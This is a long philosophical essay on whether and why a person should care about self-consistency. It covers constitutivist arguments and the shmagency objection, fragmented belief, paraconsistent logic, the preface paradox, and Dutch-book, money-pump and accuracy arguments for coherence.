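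Critics have asked how anybody could act badly if following the principles is what makes a movement an action, since someone who breaks them seems not to have acted at all. Korsgaard answers that unity comes in degrees, and that a bad action is a defective one, much as a house that lets in the rain is a defective house. But then a rather disunified agent is still an agent. The tenant could accept that he is a defective agent where his landlord is concerned, and still ask what is so good about not being defective.

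### Enoch's shmagent

Philosophers call views like Korsgaard's *constitutivism*, because they derive norms from what constitutes agency. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, uses chess to object to the whole approach. In chess, bishops move diagonally, and someone who keeps moving them in other ways is not playing chess. But a person ought to move that piece of carved wood diagonally only if they have a reason to play chess, and the rules of chess do not supply that reason.

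Enoch imagines someone who takes the same view of agency. This person tells Korsgaard, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like". He grants that he may not count as an agent, nor his movements as actions, unless he aims to constitute himself. But he is happy to be a "shmagent", which is very similar to an agent but lacks that aim, and to perform "shmactions", which are very similar to actions. He asks why he should be an agent instead.

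If the constitutivist gives him a reason, then at least one reason does not come from what constitutes agency, and her theory does not explain all norms, though she hoped it would. If she gives him no reason, he has learned only that she won't call him an agent.

The tenant could reply to Davidson or Worsnip in the same way. He might say that if a person must repair contradictions to have beliefs, then he has "shmeliefs" about his landlord and is content with them. The persuader would have won an argument about the word "belief", but the tenant would be no more inclined to find out whether the landlord is honest.

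In *Epistemic Schmagency?*, Flowerree takes the objection to be especially serious for belief. On a popular view, beliefs are correct if and only if they are true, and this standard is part of what a belief is, as sharpness is part of what makes a good knife. But someone using a knife to tap out a rhythm has no reason to sharpen it. Flowerree's example is Alex, who reads that people who overestimate their prospects tend to be happier and more successful, and decides to govern her beliefs by optimism instead of truth. We may think she is making a mistake, but it makes sense for her to ask why she should be a good believer.

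### Asking the question from inside

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, agency covers far more than any game, since playing chess, giving it up and wondering whether to take it up again are all things an agent does. Second, an agent cannot suspend her agency while she decides whether to take part in it. A chess player can stop playing to consider whether chess is worth her time, but someone who considers whether to be an agent is using the capacities she is asking about. Even a person who decides to take a sleeping pill, and so to stop being an agent until morning, is still an agent while she decides and opens the bottle.

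A shmagent who asks for a reason is already an agent, because asking for reasons and weighing them is part of what agents do. Some creatures might really be indifferent to agency. But if one happened to produce the sounds of the shmagent's speech, Ferrero thinks we would have no more need to answer it than to answer a parrot trained to recite the words.

David Velleman, another constitutivist, objects to the question "Why be an agent?" itself. If someone asks it from inside agency, the answer is simply "because you are one." If he means to ask it from outside, he has set aside every standard by which an answer could be right or wrong. Velleman compares this to asking whether a telephone is correct rather than a tree, and concludes that the shmagent hasn't yet asked a question.

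Enoch had already replied that the shmagent can concede that he cannot leave the game of agency and still play it "half-heartedly, indeed under protest", without accepting its aims as his own. In a second paper in 2011, he added that being stuck with an activity is no reason to engage in it. Flowerree supports him with the case of Sam, who has paranoid thoughts he cannot entirely get rid of. Paranoid thoughts have their own standard, since some are better specimens of paranoia than others, but Sam has no reason to try to meet it.

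Enoch also thinks it doesn't matter whether anyone could really hold the shmagent's position. He treats a sceptical challenge as a paradox that arises from things we ourselves accept, so showing that the imaginary sceptic contradicts himself answers the sceptic without resolving the paradox.

Ferrero thinks the protest makes no sense. A man who moves chess pieces at gunpoint, with no interest in winning, is only pretending to play chess. But pretending is something agents do, so nobody can merely pretend to be an agent. He allows that people may find it hard to live up to the standards of agency and may do so with some reluctance, but he thinks this shows that agency is difficult, not optional. He also accepts that constitutivism disarms this kind of sceptic without refuting him.

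Flowerree considers the result an impasse, which looks right. The question asked from outside agency is confused if all reasons arise within agency, but it is a good one if some reasons hold independently of agency. Each side relies on its own view of what reasons are, which is the point they disagree about.

*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* may offer a way round the impasse. It argues that the nature of agency can give agents reasons to act even if there is no reason to be an agent in the first place. Flowerree makes this plausible with the example of a driver who can't think why she is out driving but should still keep to the correct side of the road. Thinkers might likewise have reason to be consistent even if they have no reason to be thinkers. But a driver can know that a rule applies to her and not care about it, and the tenant never much doubted that the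 rule applied to him.

### Mostly consistent, and indifferent to the rest

Being "committed" to something can mean being bound by it or caring about it. Someone who signs a contract without reading it is committed to its terms even if she doesn't care about them, while a committed supporter of a football club does care. Korsgaard and her defenders argue mainly for the first kind of commitment, which binds thinkers and agents whether or not it moves them. To make the tenant care, a persuader needs the second kind. Aristotle and Davidson do point to dispositions that he really has, but he has had them all along, and they have not stopped him from holding both beliefs about his landlord.

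The inescapability of agency doesn't help much against the tenant either, because he isn't asking for a reason to be a thinker or an agent. He keeps thinking and leaves one conflict unresolved. As Ferrero describes constitutivism, a *systematic* failure to be guided by the requirements amounts to a loss of agency, and the tenant's failure is nowhere near systematic.

Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, raises a related problem for constitutivists, who try to base the requirements of coherence on agency. Suppose some creatures always intend what they believe to be the necessary means to their ends, except at two o'clock in the morning on Tuesdays. They deliberate and plan as we do, and it would be very hard to tell them apart from us. If agents must be completely committed to intending the necessary means, these creatures are shmagents rather than agents, and the constitutivist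 cannot explain why the requirement applies to them. She could relax her standard and count them as agents, but then being an agent doesn't oblige them to give up their exception.

She might say instead that agency is valuable. Leffler answers that this value does not clearly favour agents over shmagents who are almost exactly like them, and that it sometimes favours the shmagents. For example, it would be better to become incoherent if a burglar would otherwise kill your family.

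The Tuesday exception is obviously arbitrary, since the creatures treat like cases differently. But someone who does not mind conflicts may not mind that either, so arbitrariness is a weak reason to dismiss the example. Real exceptions usually make more sense. The Nobel laureates who apply strict standards in the laboratory but not to their religion have exempted a whole subject. If Davidson is right that minds have parts, each part of such a mind could be internally consistent.

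Leffler also describes "Mercurians", who have no separate disposition to be coherent. They take the means to their ends often enough to survive, because wanting something tends to draw their attention to ways of getting it. One could object that this tendency is itself a disposition to be coherent. If so, it operates only where they want something, and it would not resolve a conflict between two opinions that have no bearing on what they want.

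A persuader can still make some use of the tenant's existing habits. Suppose that last month he found two different departure times for the same train and looked up the right one without any persuasion. She can remind him of this and ask what is different about the landlord. Sometimes the reminder alone may start him checking. But he might answer that he looked up the train because he wanted to catch it, and then she will have to go back to what he stands to lose on his next deposit.

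## How much consistency effective thought needs

The 2009 commenter called self-consistency "the most basic aspect of effective thought". If that is right, the tenant who believes both that his landlord is honest and that his landlord is not honest should have trouble thinking about much else besides his landlord's honesty. Classical logic, the system most textbooks teach, seems to support this, because in it every statement follows from a contradiction.

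### From a contradiction to a swimming pool

Let P be "the landlord is honest" and let Q be any statement at all, such as "the flat has a swimming pool". The proof takes five lines:

1. P and not-P. (This is the contradiction.)
2. P. (From line 1.)
3. P or Q. (From line 2, since an "or" statement is true if either part is.)
4. Not-P. (From line 1.)
5. Q. (From lines 3 and 4, since one of the two is true and it isn't P.)

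Logicians call this result *ex falso quodlibet*, "from a falsehood, anything". The last step, disjunctive syllogism, is how people conclude that their keys are in the bag when they know the keys are in the coat or the bag and don't find them in the coat. The proof works for any Q, so the same five lines also prove that the flat has no swimming pool.

A set of beliefs is closed under classical logic if it contains everything that follows from its members. If a mind with such a set held even one contradiction, it would believe every statement and its denial. It would believe, for example, that paying for a record of the flat's condition will protect the deposit, and that it won't. Its beliefs could no longer favour one action over another, so consistency really would be basic to its thinking.

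The tenant, however, has never concluded that he has a swimming pool.

### Consequences that nobody draws

No one believes everything that their beliefs entail in classical logic. Cherniak points out in *Minimal Rationality* (1981) that any belief has infinitely many consequences, most of them too long to state in a lifetime. Even requiring people to draw only the *useful* consequences would be too demanding. Many mathematicians want to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, follows from the accepted axioms of number theory. None has found out, but we still say that they believe the axioms.

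Gilbert Harman added in *Change in View* (1986) that what follows from a person's beliefs can differ from what she should come to believe. Someone who sees that her beliefs imply something absurd can give one of them up instead of accepting the absurdity. He also thought people should avoid cluttering their minds with trivial consequences. Line 3 is an example, since nobody has a use for "the landlord is honest or the flat has a swimming pool" unless she is already trying to prove that there is a pool.

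The contradiction is still a problem for the tenant, but only in his dealings with the landlord. He can infer from one belief that his next deposit is safe and from the other that it isn't, and both inferences are short and natural. If somebody walked him through all five lines, he would probably take the swimming pool as a sign that something had gone wrong earlier, which is already a kind of sensitivity to conflict.

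### Beliefs in separate compartments

The philosopher David Lewis writes in *Logic for Equivocators* that he used to think Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true.

Lewis explains that his beliefs were in overlapping fragments, which he used in different situations. One fragment contained his belief about the street, another contained his belief about the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, so he believed each of the three statements but never the single statement that joins them with "and". When he put the fragments together, he changed his mind at once and decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

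Fragments stop the proof about the swimming pool in two places. If P is in one fragment and not-P is in another, no fragment contains line 1. If we skip line 1 and start from P and not-P as separate beliefs, the fragment with P yields "P or Q", but the last step also needs not-P, which is in the other fragment. Within a single fragment, a person can use classical logic without restriction. Lewis is inclined to think that fragmentation is the only way people contain their inconsistencies, though he admits that the view "would take some strenuous defending".

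Keeping beliefs apart can still lead to mistakes. Lewis could have inferred from the first fragment that the railway ran east–west, while the second included the belief that it ran north–south. His directions to a visitor could have been more or less wrong depending on which fragment he used.

Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, argues that a memory like ours has to have compartments. People can hold only about six items in mind at once, and can combine only those as premises. Everything else is in long-term memory, which is far too large to search completely before each decision. So people store related things together and search where the answer is likely to be, which causes them to miss connections between things stored apart.

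In one of his examples, Smith knows that a flame can ignite petrol and that his match has a flame, and he does not want to die. He still holds the match over a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. He is looking for light, so he does not recall what he knows about ignition. Scientists make the same kind of mistake. At least ten years before Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. They did not consider that the moulds might release something that stops bacteria, perhaps because they remembered the first fact as a laboratory nuisance and the second as theory.

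Cherniak thinks a mind with too many small compartments would break into unrelated pieces, and one with a few large, sealed compartments would be more like two people. But with no compartments at all, a person would rarely recall the right thing in time. He concludes that "Global rationality requires some local irrationality", but he doesn't claim that the arrangement people actually have is the best one.

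This explains Lewis's old beliefs better than it explains the tenant's. Lewis repaired the conflict as soon as he saw it, while the tenant has considered both beliefs together, agreed that they can't both be true, and kept them. Cherniak sets a higher standard for beliefs that someone has in mind at the same time. Suppose a man has in mind both that his landlord gets angry whenever he plays the trumpet and that he is playing it now. If he still can't work out that the landlord will be angry, something has gone badly wrong with his reasoning. Cherniak's reason for the higher standard is that people can compare only the beliefs they have recalled. If they reasoned no better about those than about the rest, mistakes would accumulate throughout their beliefs.

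The tenant might manage by separating his beliefs again after the conversation. He would think of the landlord's honesty when a friend asks him to recommend a flat, and of the missing deposit when he looks at his bank balance. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, favours models of this sort because they explain how a person can have information available for some purposes and not for others. Egan says these models still leave questions open, including how to judge the rationality of such a person.

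### A logic without the last step

Another way to contain a contradiction is to change the rules. A paraconsistent logic is one in which a contradiction does not imply everything. The philosopher Graham Priest's "logic of paradox", or LP, allows a statement to be true only, false only, or both true and false. The usual rules for the connecting words still apply:

- "Not-P" is true if P is false, and false if P is true.
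- "P and Q" is true if both parts are true, and false if either part is false.
- "P or Q" is true if either part is true, and false if both parts are false.

An inference is valid in LP if its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are, and a statement that is both true and false counts as true for this purpose. Suppose that P is both, and that Q is false only. The five lines then come out like this:

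| Line | Value |
|---|---|
| 1. P and not-P | both true and false |
| 2. P | both true and false |
| 3. P or Q | both true and false |
| 4. Not-P | both true and false |
| 5. Q | false only |

Lines 1 to 4 are all at least true and line 5 is not, so the step to line 5 is invalid in LP. In classical logic, if not-P is true then P is false, so "P or Q" can be true only if Q is true. In LP, P and not-P can both be true, so "P or Q" may be true because of P alone.

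LP gives up disjunctive syllogism, the rule that infers B from "A or B" and "not A". People can hardly do without this rule when they are looking for their keys and need to conclude that the keys are on the table because they aren't in the coat. A defender of LP can say that the rule is safe wherever we have no reason to expect contradictions, as is usually the case with the location of keys. But anyone who follows this advice has to know roughly where the contradictions are, even if she tolerates some of them.

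Someone could use LP without believing that any contradiction is true, but Priest believes that some are. His best-known example is the liar sentence, "I am lying". There are persuasive arguments that it is true and that it is false, and Priest proposes that we accept both conclusions. Lewis lists other examples that Priest and Richard Routley mention or might have mentioned. In one, a university department can accept or reject a dissertation by declaring that it does. If it made both declarations by mistake, perhaps both would take effect, and the dissertation would be accepted and not accepted. This example is not very convincing, and is much easier to explain away than the liar, because the university would surely decide that at least one of the declarations was void.

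Lewis rejects the whole proposal. He says we know for certain that no truth, without exception, could have a true negation. He admits that this is dogmatic, and that he can't defend it against Priest and Routley, who have questioned so much that he has no undisputed ground left to argue from. He concludes that philosophers can know something without being able to defend it under the rules of debate. Lewis may be reasonable to believe this, but it gives a follower of Priest no reason to change her mind, whereas Aristotle at least tried to find something his opponent would have to grant.

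Priest can think effectively whether or not he is right about the liar. He accepts a contradiction, argues for it, answers objections, and draws no silly conclusions from it. He could not do this if effective thought required complete consistency. Priest is not a model for the tenant, though, because he accepts contradictions where he thinks good arguments lead to them, whereas the tenant agrees that one of his own two beliefs must be false.

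Lewis suggests using logics like LP more modestly, to protect people from ambiguous words. Suppose Fred went to the river bank but not to the bank that keeps his money. "Fred went to the bank" is then true on one reading and false on the other. Someone who missed the ambiguity could argue that Fred went to the bank or pigs can fly, that Fred did not go to the bank, and that pigs can therefore fly. LP does not allow that inference. The tenant may also be using "honest" in two senses, sometimes to mean that the landlord doesn't lie and sometimes that the landlord pays what he owes. If so, it would be simpler to ask the tenant what he means than to give him a new logic.

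### The author who expects a mistake

The tenant would be better off without his inconsistency. But the preface paradox, a puzzle David Makinson published in 1965, suggests that some inconsistencies are reasonable.

An author has written a book containing 100 claims. She has checked each one and is 99% sure of it. If the claims are independent, so that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another no more or less likely, the probability that they are all true is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

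0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So she should be only about 37% confident that the book has no mistakes. With 500 claims, which is not many for a history book, the figure falls to about 0.7%. She writes in the preface that the book must contain an error. She now believes each of the 500 claims and also that at least one of them is false, and these 501 beliefs cannot all be true. But it is hard to see what she should change. She has good evidence for every claim, and it would be arrogant to say she had made no mistakes.

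The exact figures depend on the claims being independent. If they all came from one chronicle, they might be all true or all false, and she could be nearly as confident in the whole book as in any one page. Most books have enough separate sources for the puzzle to arise.

Her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, which allow her to be 99% sure of each claim and less than 1% sure that all of them are true. The conflict appears only when we describe her as *believing* each claim. Some philosophers would say that she merely thinks each claim very likely, but this view implies that people believe very little history, since they are rarely more than 99% sure of what they read in history books.

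Keith Lehrer thought that people should refuse to accept "at least some of my beliefs are false", because accepting it guarantees that their beliefs are inconsistent. Cherniak answers that anyone with as many beliefs as a normal person is very probably inconsistent already, so adding this one does little further harm, and it is very likely true. He adds that the size of the set matters. Saying "it is raining, and one of the statements on this list is false" would be absurd if the list contained only the statement that it is raining, but saying the same kind of thing about everything one believes is much more sensible.

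The author can avoid concluding that she has a swimming pool without using compartments or a special logic. To get the contradiction "P and not-P", she would have to join all her claims into one long statement. Her confidence in that statement falls as she adds claims, from 99% for one to about 90% for ten, and eventually to almost nothing. She therefore has a good reason to stop long before the end, even with the whole book in front of her.

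The author sees all her beliefs clearly and seems to feel no pull to give any of them up. If so, her beliefs are inconsistent without being incoherent in Worsnip's sense. Worsnip leaves open whether rationality requires logical consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly limits its standard case of irrationality to *obviously* inconsistent beliefs.

The author's case does little to excuse the tenant's inconsistency. The author doesn't know which of her 500 claims is wrong, and she might spend a year rechecking them all and still miss the mistake. If a reader told her that two of her dates conflicted, she would look them up. The tenant already knows which two of his beliefs conflict, and he could probably settle the matter by reading his tenancy agreement.

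### Checking everything

Suppose someone wanted all her beliefs to be consistent. She could check them with the textbook method, which is to write out a truth table, with one row for each combination of true and false, and look for a row in which all the beliefs are true. If no such row exists, the beliefs are inconsistent. Two simple statements need four rows, and each further independent statement doubles the number, so ten need 1,024. A hundred would need so many that a machine checking a million rows a second would take about 40 million billion years.

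Cherniak gives a more extreme example in the book *Minimal Rationality* (1986), which grew out of his article. He imagines a computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, and that runs for 20 billion years, the estimated age of the universe at the time. He says it could not finish the table for 138 independent beliefs. The arithmetic is right. If a proton is 10⁻¹⁵ metres wide, light crosses it in about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. Twenty billion years is about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the computer could check about 1.9 × 10⁴¹ rows, which is enough for 137 beliefs (1.7 × 10⁴¹ rows) but not for 138 (3.5 × 10⁴¹). More recent figures for the proton's width and the universe's age lower the limit by only two beliefs.

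Truth tables are a slow way to check consistency, and nobody needs one to see that "he is honest" conflicts with "he is not honest". Computer scientists call the general task the satisfiability problem, or SAT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of checking whether a conference schedule can meet all its requirements together. Programs often solve large problems of this kind quickly, but nobody has found a method that is quick in every case. So the figure of 138 exaggerates the difficulty for most sets of beliefs, but no one can promise to find every conflict among a person's many thousands of beliefs.

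Cherniak concludes that having beliefs requires *minimal* consistency, meaning that a believer would remove some of the inconsistencies that arose among her beliefs, but not necessarily all of them. He argues for this by ruling out two alternatives, that believers need no consistency and that they need perfect consistency. In a Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes wants to know where a woman has hidden a photograph, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", and she runs to save it. Holmes could predict this because he knew what she wanted and believed. If believers could have any number of inconsistencies, she might also have had a belief that conflicted with the one about fire, and acted on that instead. Holmes could not then have predicted her actions from her beliefs. But if having beliefs required removing every inconsistency, no one would have any beliefs.

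Cherniak argues that it would be irrational even to try for perfect consistency, since a person nearly always has better things to do. Davidson also thought that beliefs must be largely consistent, but Cherniak complains that Davidson often wrote as though they had to be completely consistent.

"Some but not all" is vague. The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked what could guide us in choosing a standard short of perfection. Cherniak's answer is psychology, especially facts about which inferences people find easy and how they organise their memories. *The Universality of Logic* objects that this leaves too much to psychology, and that every rational creature must have certain logical abilities. Cherniak leaves open whether there are any such abilities. If one of them is the ability to see that a statement conflicts with its denial, the tenant has it, though he does nothing about the conflicts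 he sees. He also easily meets Cherniak's requirement, because he is reasonably consistent about most things.

### Conflicts that affect what someone is doing

Cherniak distinguishes what a person must do to have beliefs at all from what she ought to do to be rational. To be rational, she ought to draw every feasible conclusion that, as far as she can tell, would help her get what she wants. A similar standard for consistency would be that she ought to deal with the conflicts among her beliefs that she can feasibly find and that affect what she is trying to do. This standard is much weaker than complete consistency, and it is hard to see how anyone could think effectively without meeting it most of the time. Suppose a nurse believes both that a patient has had his noon dose and that he hasn't. If the conflict doesn't matter to her, she can't use her beliefs to decide whether to give him the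 medicine.

An agent can deal with a conflict without resolving it. A traveller who remembers two departure times for the same train, 9.10 and 9.40, can arrive at nine and catch it without ever finding out which time is right. An agent indifferent to self-consistency could do the same, and could be quite good at it. The nurse can't work around her conflict this way, because giving a second dose and missing the only one may both be dangerous, so she has to check the chart.

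Cherniak says that inconsistent beliefs are always relevant to each other to some extent, whatever the person wants. That is a reason to look into the conflicts that are easy to settle, but not to search for the rest. If the tenant also has two incompatible opinions about Richard III, he can probably keep both for life without thinking less effectively about his deposit.

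## Arguments from what inconsistency costs

The tenant who doesn't care about contradicting himself still cares about losing his deposit, so a persuader can show him that his inconsistency gets in the way of something he wants. Even Williams would count that as giving him a reason, since it starts from motives the tenant already has. Philosophers have developed three general arguments of this sort, about bets, trades and accuracy.

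### Two tickets on the weather

Suppose a man is 0.6 confident that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 confident that it will not. One ticket pays £1 if it rains, and another pays £1 if it doesn't. If his confidence guides his betting in the usual way, he will think 60p a fair price for either ticket, and a bookmaker sells him both.

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the two tickets | £1.20 | £1.20 |
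| Winnings | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| Result | 20p lost | 20p lost |

Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side a *Dutch book*. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in the 1920s, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it. If the man were only 0.4 confident of each outcome, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from him instead, paying 80p for the pair and collecting £1. The loss grows as the beliefs conflict more. A man who was 0.9 confident that his landlord was honest, and 0.9 confident that he wasn't, would lose 80p on a pair of tickets.

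The same trick works on conflicts that are harder to see. Say the tenant is 0.3 confident that he will get his whole deposit back, 0.3 confident that he will get only part of it back, and 0.5 confident that he will get at least something. The bookmaker sells him tickets on the first two outcomes for 30p each and buys a ticket on the third from him for 50p. The tenant is now 10p down, and will stay so however much the landlord returns. If he gets any money back, one of his two tickets pays him £1 and he owes the bookmaker £1 on the third, and if he gets nothing, no ticket pays.

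Becoming coherent removes this danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits Lehman and Kemeny with independently proving in 1955 that nobody can make a Dutch book against credences that obey the laws of probability, provided the bets are suitably restricted. Without that result, the Dutch book argument would give no reason to become coherent, since coherent people might be just as exposed.

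The man can still refuse to bet, and he may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit him. He might even meet someone whose bets guarantee him a profit. If he thinks 60p is a fair price for each ticket, he should be as willing to sell the tickets as to buy them. Someone who bought both from him would pay £1.20 and collect £1, so the man would be certain to gain 20p. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book" and points out that it seems to support incoherence exactly as well as the Dutch book supports coherence.

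Hájek also broke the tie by assuming that people accept bets they consider favourable as well as bets they consider fair. A coherent person who was 0.5 confident of rain and 0.5 confident of no rain would then buy both tickets at 40p each and be certain to make 20p. Everyone can therefore make a sure gain, but only incoherent people are exposed to sure losses. Even so, the man loses nothing until a bookmaker offers him the bets.

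The same kind of loss can occur without a bookmaker, though. Imagine a stallholder with the man's credences. She pays 60p for an umbrella that she can sell for £1 if it rains, and 60p for a tub of ice cream that she can sell for £1 if it doesn't. Whichever she fails to sell is worthless by the evening, so she loses 20p a day on every such pair. She would have to give up her stall to avoid betting on the weather. But if she notices at the end of the week that she is losing money, she can buy less stock without ever thinking about her credences.

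Another difficulty is that someone may be willing to make each of two bets but not both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a man with four dollars who needs two for the bus home. He might risk two dollars on either bet, but he won't risk all four.

Ramsey may not have been very interested in the money. He wrote that the choices of a person with incoherent credences "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". The man with the tickets values the pair at £1.20 if he considers them one at a time, but at £1 if he notices that together they are certain to pay £1. Many philosophers now think that this inconsistency is the real defect and that the loss to the bookmaker only illustrates it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument does establish, under idealised assumptions, a defect in how such a person evaluates options.

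This interpretation avoids the problem of the missing bookmaker, but it makes the argument much less useful for persuading someone who is indifferent to consistency. It amounts to telling him that he puts two different values on the same thing, which he doesn't mind. He might mind losing 20p, so the version about losing money has a better chance of persuading him, even though philosophers think it is weaker.

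### Paying to go round in a circle

The second argument is about preferences. In an example from Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. If A, B and C are the cups with one, two and three lumps, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

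Suppose that she has cup A, and that each of these preferences is strong enough for her to pay a penny to act on it. A café owner makes her three offers:

1. She pays a penny to swap A for C.
2. She pays a penny to swap C for B.
3. She pays a penny to swap B for A.

She has the cup she started with and is three pence poorer, and the owner can start again. This is a *money pump*.

If she knows in advance what the offers will be, she can avoid being exploited by reasoning backwards from the last one. At the third offer she would swap B for A. So accepting the second offer would leave her with A in the end, while declining it would leave her with C, which she prefers to A. Knowing that she will decline the second offer, she accepts the first and ends up paying only a penny for a cup she prefers.

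For a while many philosophers thought that foresight of this kind made circular preferences safe. In *Money pump with foresight* (2000), Wlodek Rabinowicz described a pump that works despite foresight, because the exploiter persists. But in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), Gustafsson and Rabinowicz criticize the backward reasoning behind that pump, which assumes that a person would keep choosing rationally, and trusting herself to do so, even after an irrational choice.

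*Money-Pump Arguments* describes a pump that avoids this problem by asking for the money first. The coffee drinker again has cup A, and the owner tells her that he will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. She pays a penny and keeps A.
2. She swaps A for B.
3. She swaps A for C.

If she reached the third offer, she would take C, because she prefers it to A. So the second offer is a choice between B now and C later, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A for a penny and B for nothing. She prefers A to B by more than a penny, so she pays the café owner the penny. She could have kept A for nothing by declining all three offers, but she knows she would accept the second.

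She might resolve at the start to decline every offer. Gustafsson argues that this does not work, but his pump relies on the assumption that what it is rational to choose at each point depends only on what can still happen. A forum post, *Money Pump Arguments Assume Memoryless Agents*, calls assumptions like this very unrealistic, and people do remember what they have just paid for. A person could make it a rule never to buy back something she has given up. In the original pump, this rule would limit her losses by making her decline the third offer, but her circular preferences would already have cost her two pence and left her with B, which she likes less than the cup she started with.

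Gustafsson thinks it is irrelevant how likely anyone is to meet such a café owner, because whether a person is rational should not depend on her luck. That is a fair answer to a philosopher who says that circular preferences are rational as long as exploiters are rare, but it does not help the coffee drinker, who wants to know whether she will lose money. Experimenters have had to find out separately what people with circular preferences do when offered such trades.

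She could also lose something by straightening out her preferences. David Thorstad, in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, describes a car buyer who compares prices first but ignores differences of less than $1,000. When two prices are that close, she picks the car that is clearly safer. She is looking at three cars:

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
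| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

She picks A over B because the prices are close and A is safer, and she picks B over C for the same reason. But she picks C over A because C is $1,200 cheaper, so her choices form a circle. She could avoid this by letting even the smallest price difference decide, but then she would buy the cheapest car even if one costing $50 more was far safer.

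Thorstad concludes that people with limited time and memory often have to accept less accurate judgements or worse decisions to be more coherent. The car buyer could make choices that are both sensible and coherent by deciding how many dollars a star is worth to her and scoring every car on a single scale. But that would take longer, and she might reasonably think that removing a circle nobody is going to exploit is not worth the extra time.

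### Closer to the truth, rain or shine

The third argument does not need an exploiter. Credences are accurate if they are high for things that are true and low for things that are false. One way to score them is to count a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, take the difference between that number and the person's credence, square it, and add up the results. A lower total is better. The man who is 0.6 confident of rain and 0.6 confident of no rain gets the same total whatever happens:

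- If it rains: (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52
- If it stays dry: (0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.6)² = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52

If he were 0.5 confident of each, his total would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. So he can work out without looking at the sky that these credences are certain to be more accurate than his.

Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* summarises an argument that the philosopher James Joyce made in 1998 and Richard Pettigrew later developed. For any incoherent credences and any reasonable measure of accuracy, some coherent credences are certain to be more accurate, while no credences are certain to be more accurate than coherent ones.

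The argument depends heavily on which measures are reasonable. If we add up the differences without squaring them, the man scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and someone who is 0.5 confident of each outcome scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so neither does better. Defenders of the argument have a good reason to reject that measure, because it rewards exaggeration. A woman who is 0.7 confident of rain would expect her best score from claiming to be certain of it, whereas if we square the differences, she would expect her best score from reporting 0.7.

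The argument shows that the man's credences are faulty, but not which ones he should have instead. Konek discusses the case of Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, but is 0.2 confident of heads and 0.2 confident of tails. His squared error is 0.68 however the coin lands. Becoming 0.5 confident of each would be certain to reduce it to 0.50, but that would be silly given what he knows about the coin. With credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.8 in tails, his error would be 1.28 if the coin landed heads and 0.08 if it landed tails. Given the coin's chances, his average error would be 0.2 × 1.28 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.32, which is lower than 0.50.

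Someone could also reply that she doesn't care about accuracy. Flowerree's Alex, who decided to be guided by optimism, wouldn't care about it. Most people do want to be right about things they will act on, so a persuader will usually find some subject on which this argument applies. But the gain in accuracy may be small. The man with the credences of 0.6 would improve his score by only 0.02 if he made them coherent. If he read a good forecast and became 0.9 confident of rain and 0.1 confident of no rain, his error would fall to 0.02 if it rained, though it would rise to 1.62 if it didn't. Somebody who wants accurate beliefs may therefore do better to look for evidence than to check that his credences add up. Konek points out that conspiracy theorists and outstanding forecasters may both be perfectly coherent.

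### Going part of the way

No human being could become perfectly coherent. The laws of probability require complete confidence in every logical truth, however complicated. A student may know that a formula is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood without knowing which. Being 0.5 confident of it seems sensible, but it violates those laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trying to remove all inconsistencies like this would be "both hopeless and counterproductive" for most people.

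It can be hard to tell whether a set of bets guarantees a profit. In an example adapted from a comment on the forum post *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, someone offers *n* tickets on complicated statements, each costing £1 and paying £*n* + 1 if its statement is true. A person who buys them all spends £*n*, so she profits if at least one ticket wins. Her profit is guaranteed if and only if the statements cannot all be false. Working that out is in general about as hard as the satisfiability problem, so a bookmaker may be unable to find the bets that would exploit an incoherent person.

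Someone who will never be fully coherent might therefore ask why she should bother to become *more* coherent. If only perfect coherence protected her from sure losses, falling slightly short would be no better than falling far short. In "Why Be (Approximately) Coherent?" (2018), Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel show that moving closer to coherence can make her credences more accurate and, at the same time, make her less vulnerable to Dutch books. Earlier research had suggested each benefit but had not settled whether a person could get both at once.

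The man with the two tickets can do it by lowering both of his credences by the same amount:

| Confidence in rain and in no rain | Squared error, whatever happens | Sure loss on the two tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.520 | 20p |
| 0.58 and 0.58 | 0.513 | 16p |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.505 | 10p |
| 0.52 and 0.52 | 0.501 | 4p |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.500 | nothing |

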